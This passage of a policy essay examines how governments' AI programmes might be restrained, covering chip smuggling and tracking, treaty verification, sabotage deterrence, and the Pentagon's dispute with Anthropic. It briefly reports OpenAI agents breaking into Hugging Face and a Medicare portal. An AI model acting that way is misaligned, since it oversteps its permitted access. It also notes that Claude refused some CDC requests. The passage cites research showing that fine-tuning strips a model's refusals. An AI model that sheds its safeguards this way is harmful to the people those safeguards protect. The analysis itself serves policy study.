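Weapons plants remained largely outside the new regulator's authority, and the agency that owned them continued to inspect them. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, an Energy Department plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor running the plant later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Congress had created an independent safety board for such plants in 1988. The board can inspect them and make recommendations that the energy secretary must answer publicly, but it cannot order a plant to close.

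The comparison with AI is imperfect. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse to license a reactor, whereas the June order disclaims any power to license a model. Reactors also take years to build and stay in one place, so inspectors had more time. But the split suggests that a sensible first step is to take safety testing away from officials whose main job is to promote AI or obtain it for the state. Returning CAISI to the Commerce Department would not quite achieve this, because the department exists largely to promote American business. And no separation of civilian oversight would protect people from military AI unless Congress also gave somebody the right to inspect it.

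### What independence could fix

The table shows how four common features of independent bodies would affect each problem.

| Feature | The law exempts the state | The overseer reports to those it must restrain | Safety information helps the state acquire AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | No effect | Makes it harder to dismiss a director over an unwelcome finding | Slight; a secure director can more safely refuse an improper request |
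| Its own budget | No effect | Weakens the threat of cuts; pays for staff who do not depend on other agencies | Slight; the body needs less help from the security agencies |
| Duty to publish | No effect on uses it may not inspect | Makes it unlawful to halt all publication on a White House instruction | Reveals what officials know about a model, but not what they do with it |
| Reports to the legislature | Helps only if the body may inspect secret uses | Gives it a way round the president | Lets legislators ask who received the information and why |

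A duty to publish would have made the most difference to CAISI in 2026. If the law had required the centre to release its assessments, officials could not have blocked them with a private instruction, and Congress would not have spent August asking what had happened to them. The Pentagon might need such a duty too. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged its renamed AI office to give the public more of the information its predecessor used to supply.

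Fixed terms do not reliably protect officials from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the nuclear regulator's five commissioners, years before his term ended. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal. A testing body with one director would be open to the same legal challenge.

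Inspectors general work inside departments but also report to Congress, and they can investigate classified programmes, which partly solves the problem of access. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

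None of the four features would bring military AI under a law that exempts it, or stop a president from using the Defense Production Act. Legislators would have to change those laws. They could give a body with suitable security clearances the right to inspect government AI. They could also forbid agencies from using safety information to acquire a model or deploy it in operations, and require a log of everyone who receives that information.

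But a president and Congress could lift such a ban in an emergency. Congress relaxed the legal confidentiality of individual census answers in March 1942, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Inspectors can protect a model better by testing it on the developer's computers and never keeping a copy. They would then have only their findings to hand over, though the government could still learn from these which developer to approach.

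## Can one country's oversight restrain another country's AI programme?

Congress could authorise inspections of American military laboratories, but not of Chinese ones. A foreign state's project also doesn't have to file quarterly summaries in California or report incidents to the AI Office in Brussels. The EU can apply its rules to foreign companies that sell models in Europe because it can shut them out of its market, but it can't use that threat against a government that builds AI for its own army and has nothing to sell there.

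Oversight at home can even help a foreign rival if it slows a domestic company but not the rival. If US developers lead by seven months and a regulator delays their next model by three, the lead shrinks to four. The loss is smaller if the rival learns by copying American models, because the delay then slows the rival too. The loss also depends on which activities officials delay. Writing a summary for California takes some staff time but doesn't stop a company from training a model, whereas a ban on large training runs in one country could end that country's lead within a year.

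### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many test scores into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match each top score set by an American model.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2026) put the gap at only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, but it used a different measure, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Voters may like two chatbots about equally even if one is far better at week-long programming tasks. The index of test scores is probably a better guide to dangerous capability, though developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

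Both estimates compare models that companies have released, so they exclude any secret military model and any model that an American developer keeps for internal use. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are businesses, and the Chinese state does not automatically have what they build. The separation isn't complete, though. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes Alibaba as having ties to military researchers and state-owned arms makers.

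Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief gives Beijing little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

### Protecting models from theft

A country that stole the best American model would catch up at once, so a US regulator can do most to restrain a foreign programme by improving the security of domestic developers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security. Level 3 should stop organised criminals and company insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state intelligence services, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

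The security levels that developers publicly claim are well below level 5. Google claimed level 2 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Anthropic uses its own scale, and in May 2025 it adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state services that target the company with new methods, so it falls below RAND's level 4.

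One of Anthropic's security measures limits how fast data can leave its systems. A model's weights might take up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the company's monitors flagged any steady flow above one megabyte per second, a thief who stayed below that rate would need at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, during which security staff could discover the theft.

A top state service is harder to stop because it doesn't need to use the network. It can recruit or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or save an unknown software flaw for a target that justifies using it. It can keep trying for years, and its officers rarely face consequences for a failed attempt because the victim's police can't reach them. RAND's researchers thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.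 A developer that accepts such help gives access to the agencies most likely to want the model for themselves.

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop others from copying some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. A developer can limit distillation by checking who its customers are, and a regulator could require those checks.

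President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, but the Commerce Department never enforced it. The department withdrew the licence requirement for weights in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The requirement would not have stopped thieves from taking weights abroad without a licence.

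### What chip controls reveal

Export controls on chips slow a foreign AI programme. They also produce records about computing power in places American inspectors cannot visit. Sellers know what they shipped and to whom, customs officers record what crossed a border, and investigators can compare the two. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain most of the difference.

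Electricity provides another check. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity.

The Singapore company Megaspeed is the best-known case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

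US officials had noticed suspicious activity involving Megaspeed in 2024, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The Business Times reports that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed over roughly the next eight months. The government knew a fair amount about this customer well before anyone stopped the shipments.

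Estimates of how much computing power has been smuggled into China are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Epoch's figures also imply that China legally bought or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Smuggled chips could therefore provide anywhere from a fifth to well over half of China's computing power. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together provide almost half.

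Even with an exact count of chips, Washington would not know how they are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs rules on identifying customers before it can know how China uses computing power. A Commerce Department rule introduced some of these requirements on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. They are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers.

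The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Customers with American parent companies are exempt if the seller files monthly reports that name the parties, the destination and the number of chips. Malaysia separately plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

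The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in training, and developers typically achieve about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. But a customer who could spread the work across 100 rentals of that size could finish the run in about 39 days. The rule counts linked data centres together, though officials would first have to discover the link.

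Congress may soon also require tracking of the chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill. None was law yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

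One form of tracking relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replied this quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur could not be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network might have caused the delay. A disconnected chip gives no reply, but officials would then at least know where to send an inspector.

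The bill would let the Commerce Department choose a weaker method than this. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March text would accept "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, and would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The complaint about inspections is well founded. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers had already deceived inspectors who gave notice.

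Tighter controls can also reduce what officials see. Nvidia has stopped selling China its H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell there, and American sellers have no record of the chips China makes instead.

### How inspectors would check an agreement

A treaty to limit AI training would need evidence about how countries use their chips as well as where the chips are. Barnett describes a system in which countries ban training above a computing threshold, move AI chips into monitored data centres and let their rivals check that they are complying.

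Each government would first declare its large computing sites and how many chips they hold. Other governments could check this against chipmakers' sales, satellite images and electricity use. This is fairly practical today because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

Inspectors would then visit and could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator had secretly removed 1 per cent of the chips from a site, and inspectors picked 300 at random from the declared list, the chance that at least one would be missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The operator must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will ask for.

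Checking that chips are used as declared is harder. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 29 days. If its operator says the chips spent the month answering customers' questions, inspectors need a way to check without reading the customers' data. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with undeclared training. The auditor can run this test without learning what the chip is computing. Engineers have not yet shown that such methods can reliably withstand a state that controls the building. If rivals did not trust the monitors, Barnett's last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but the chips' owners would then lose all the income from running existing models.

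| Step | What works today | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large sites | Sales records, satellite images and power use reveal most of the largest | Smuggled or stockpiled chips; military sites |
| Inspect them | Counting chips and checking random samples | Advance notice; refusal of access |
| Compare declared with actual use | Chip numbers and power use set an upper limit on training | Tampering with monitors; training disguised as permitted work |
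| Look for training elsewhere | Intelligence agencies; suspicious data traffic between sites | Training spread over many small sites; methods that need fewer chips |

Hidden chips are the most serious problem. If Epoch's median estimate is right, the chips smuggled into China could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than five days. They belong to many owners, but a state that gathered a tenth of them in one undeclared building would need about six weeks. Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to let rivals into military data centres. An honest government would then have trouble proving that it was hiding nothing.

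Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, even though part of it was at Tuwaitha, a complex where the agency regularly inspected declared nuclear material. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules that give inspectors wider access to undeclared sites, but these apply only in countries that accept them.

Training dispersed across many sites would leave no single site large enough to find. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that dispersed training creates, though a skilled state might disguise it. Interviews with leading researchers could help for now, because so few people can advance the frontier that others would notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. That sign would be lost if AI could do their research instead.

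### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the threat of sabotage can restrain a state's AI programme without inspectors or that state's consent. They argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Either could be ruinous, so the state has good reason to sabotage the project first. If every government expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance.

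The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states can deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, and argues that it already describes relations between the major powers. The possible steps escalate from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations and, in the worst case, bombing. To keep a conflict limited, the paper recommends that governments make these steps clear to one another and build large data centres far from cities.

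For deterrence to work, a rival must detect the project in time and be able to stop it. If each side had a 70 per cent chance of detecting the other's project, and sabotage then had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, the project would still survive 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). A government that expected to gain world dominance might well accept those odds, unless it also feared retaliation. The smuggling estimates suggest that 60 per cent could be too high, because a country can't target chips it hasn't found.

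Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that spies can read employees' messages and recruit insiders, and that a large project is very hard to keep secret. This is probably true of today's American companies. But the level 5 security that would stop China from stealing a model would also stop it from learning how close the model was to superintelligence. The United States therefore cannot fully achieve that security and still give China the view of its laboratories that MAIM requires.

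The threat also has to be credible. Three RAND researchers argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, over a project whose results are still uncertain. AI research also becomes automated gradually, so there may be no obvious point at which a president should order sabotage, and a rival could keep going in the hope that the order is never given.

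Sabotage need not lead to war, at least when the attacker can deny it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran did not go to war over it, but it replaced the machines fairly quickly. Open attacks carry more risk and may drive a programme into secrecy. Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor helped push Iraq towards the secret nuclear programme that inspectors later missed.

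MAIM may therefore discourage a government from announcing a race for dominance, including one run as a national project. It is much less likely to stop a quiet effort that looks like ordinary commercial progress. Each attempt to enforce MAIM could also start the war it is supposed to prevent.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, mainly about avoiding accidents. In late September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were still setting up the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US,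 China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and a vaguer one from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Neither account includes a way to verify compliance, and checking who gives the orders inside a military command is much harder than counting the chips in a building.

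Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that a treaty limiting AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident channel is a smaller goal that could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. But the two sides have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

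Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI told the US government about its model's access to a Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. If the portal had been Chinese, the Chinese government could have discovered the intrusion weeks before the US government knew about it.

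## Can courts, legislatures, suppliers and AI systems restrain a government?

Americans who fear their own president's use of AI have to rely on people and institutions at home, whereas a foreign government that fears an American AI programme can threaten to sabotage it. The officials who regulate AI companies have little authority over the White House, but suppliers can refuse to sell to the government, judges can rule against officials, and Congress can investigate or withhold money. An AI system might also refuse an unlawful order.

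A check on a government must learn of abuses, be able to act without the executive's consent, and still work once AI has replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part.

| Counterweight | Does it learn of the abuse? | Can it act without the executive's consent? | Does it work after automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier | Rarely, unless its contract lets it see how officials use the model | It can refuse to sell a new model, but may be unable to switch off one it has delivered | Yes, while the government needs its next model and has no substitute |
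| Courts | Only if someone with evidence sues | They can rule, but officials have to carry out the ruling | Less well, because fewer people are left to obey a judge over a president |
| Congress | Through subpoenas, required reports and leaks | It can investigate and refuse money; most new laws need the president's signature | Partly; it keeps control of money but loses witnesses |
| AI that refuses clearly unlawful orders | It sees its own instructions, but perhaps not their purpose | Yes, until someone retrains or replaces it | Yes, if its training holds |
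| Several suppliers, with access shared across branches | Rivals and legislators can test each other's claims | Only if the government cannot manage with one compliant supplier | Yes, if the models differ enough |

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. They got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025, and that July the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

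Anthropic could not enforce these limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic would probably have learned from news reports if an officer had used Claude to watch Americans.

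In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in emails that he thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

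Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

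Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

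The government's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called in real time. He also objected to the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

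### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* gave the company temporary protection later that month. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

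Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its argument that the company could regain access to a deployed model. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

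The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law it applied covers "any person", while the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. The ruling depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought officials had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, whereas Lin thought they were retaliating for its criticism. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read this law, too, as requiring malicious intent (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit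 Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the courts also weighed this incident differently. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The majority in Washington counted the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail during an operation.

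Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

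Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, and agencies outside the Pentagon may use Claude. The Pentagon, however, can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to put at risk contractors who rely on Anthropic.

The courts therefore acted against the executive's wishes, at least in San Francisco, but rather slowly. Lin's final ruling took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's took 200. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it roughly triples in 200 days. The temporary injunction, which is the remedy that would matter most in an emergency, came much sooner.

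Anthropic also knew it was being punished, because officials had announced it on social media. Most victims of government AI would lack that advantage. A person whom an AI system had secretly selected for investigation might never learn enough to sue successfully, as happened to the challengers of NSA surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty*. Even a judge who rules in time needs officials to obey. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, and the threat of jail for contempt would not work on an AI system.

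### What the refusal achieved

Dropping Anthropic delayed the Pentagon but did not leave it without AI. On 5 March it gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and as of September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off them by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The replacement would thus take about seven months, although vetting Anthropic for top-secret work had taken 18. The military kept using Claude in the meantime, including to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

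OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It says its contracts also prohibit using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic lost the contract, but if OpenAI's terms are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon accepted similar limits from its rival. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The exact wording of the contracts would show whether a limit applies to everything the Pentagon does or only to what the law already forbids.

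Anthropic survived its refusal. It had warned the D.C. Circuit of cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but on 19 November it listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to keep refusing. Michael said the next day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, but other parts of the government wanted its products. The NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using its Mythos model in the spring.

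A supplier's refusal can still restrain a government that has automated its army, because it does not depend on soldiers. But it works only if the government needs something new from the company. A copy of Claude that has already been delivered keeps working even if Anthropic objects, and a government that trained its own models would not need a supplier's agreement.

### Who should decide lawful military use

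Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. A principle that lets one supplier forbid autonomous weapons would also let another forbid the defence of an ally it disliked. Michael argued on CNBC that weapons developers are a large part of the military's supply chain, so a model they cannot use for weapons is of limited value to the military.

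The argument is strongest for individual operations, and Anthropic accepted it there. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is weaker for general terms that both sides agree on in advance, because a buyer who dislikes them can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds when the officials who want to use the model are the first to decide what is lawful. Since 2018 US police have generally needed a warrant to demand a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company, yet agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. An AI system could search such data on everyone at once, and the surveillance that Anthropic was worried about might well be legal.

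Congress is elected too, and it could settle the matter with more legitimacy than a company or a defence secretary. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

### The Church Committee

Suppliers have often helped the government rather than refusing it. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams without a warrant. The public learned of the programme, SHAMROCK, from a Senate investigation led by Frank Church.

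The Senate created Church's committee in January 1975 by 82 votes to 4, a month after the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, about 150 staff, and the power to demand documents and testimony. It interviewed more than 800 people and found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years, and that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. It also found that between 1969 and 1973 the Internal Revenue Service had kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and had started some tax investigations for political reasons.

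Church made SHAMROCK public in November 1975, although President Ford's administration wanted it kept secret. The committee published its findings on CIA assassination plots the same month over Ford's objections, so it did not need the executive's consent once its members were willing to act.

The investigation led the Senate to set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House to do the same in 1977. It also led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required the government to get orders from a special court for much of its spying inside the United States. The same committees and court later let the NSA collect phone records in secret, so oversight bodies created after public exposure can end up approving surveillance confidentially.

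Congress did badly on the first test, since some of these programmes stayed hidden for 30 years and came to light only with a newspaper's help. Such programmes could be harder to uncover in an automated agency. Church's staff relied on officials' memories of what they had done and on memos they had written to one another, and an automated agency might have fewer of both. AI systems could leave fuller records than any human office, but only if the law required agencies to keep those records and someone outside the agency held a copy.

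### Congress after the 2026 elections

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control both houses and therefore the committees that issue subpoenas. They can demand the government's AI contracts, its legal interpretation of "lawful use" and a list of any models that developers have altered for it. They can call Hegseth or Michael to testify and ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to examine how a department uses AI.

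Committees can also demand records from suppliers, who are less able than a president to delay. But suppliers can disclose only what they know. Anthropic could have given Congress its contract and its emails with Michael, but not the Pentagon's prompts.

Officials can easily satisfy existing reporting duties without disclosing much. One of the laws behind Anthropic's designation required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and to decide that milder measures would not work. Lin found that the letters Hegseth sent did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

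An administration can also ignore a subpoena. If Congress votes to hold an official in contempt, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena may take years. The House subpoenaed President Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Classification limits who in Congress can ask informed questions. Members do not need security clearances, but agencies decide how much to show them, and the staff who would understand a technical document do need clearances. A president can restrict notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so Senator Mike Gravel could read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. A senator who read out secret documents about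 a military AI programme would risk punishment by the Senate and probably the loss of further briefings.

To forbid a use of AI over the president's objection, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. In 2019 it passed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Congress's best chance is to put conditions on AI in the annual defence bill, which members of both parties want to pass. When Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days.

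Refusing money is easier because either house can do it alone. This power should survive automation fairly well, since the government would still have to pay for data centres' electricity and chips even where AI replaced salaried staff. But it takes effect slowly, and a president who already has an obedient automated army may act before the next budget.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An automated army would be less dangerous if its software refused to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers build AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws on their behalf. The paper contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would commit a crime if it helped their employer and they could get away with it. It argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, even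 if it gives them no rights, and that the case for this is especially strong when the agents work for a government.

Military law already holds people to a similar standard. American soldiers should presume that orders are lawful, but they cannot excuse a crime by citing an order that anyone of ordinary sense would have known was illegal. An AI system trained to this standard would refuse to destroy ballots or fire on a peaceful crowd. It would follow an order whose legality reasonable lawyers dispute, perhaps after recording an objection.

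The legality of many dangerous orders is disputed. As of October 2026, one court had ruled that the Pentagon could not ban Anthropic under one law, and another had ruled that it could under a different law. Somebody has to tell an AI system whose interpretation to accept. If it defers to the executive's own lawyers, a president can change its limits by getting those lawyers to change their advice. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved brutal interrogation methods in a secret memo that the department withdrew two years later. Deferring to court rulings would be safer, but judges may not have ruled on a new kind of order.

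An official could also divide an unlawful plan, such as arresting the president's critics, into lawful tasks for separate copies of a model. One copy might list people who attended a protest, another might find their addresses, and a third might plan police patrols for Sunday morning. The system would need to share information between its copies to detect the plan, and that would itself require a kind of surveillance.

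Anyone who can retrain a model can also train it to stop refusing requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to remove many of an OpenAI model's refusals. Developers have improved their defences since, but a government that holds a model's weights could keep trying indefinitely. The law would therefore have to require a department to get approval from someone outside the executive before using a modified version.

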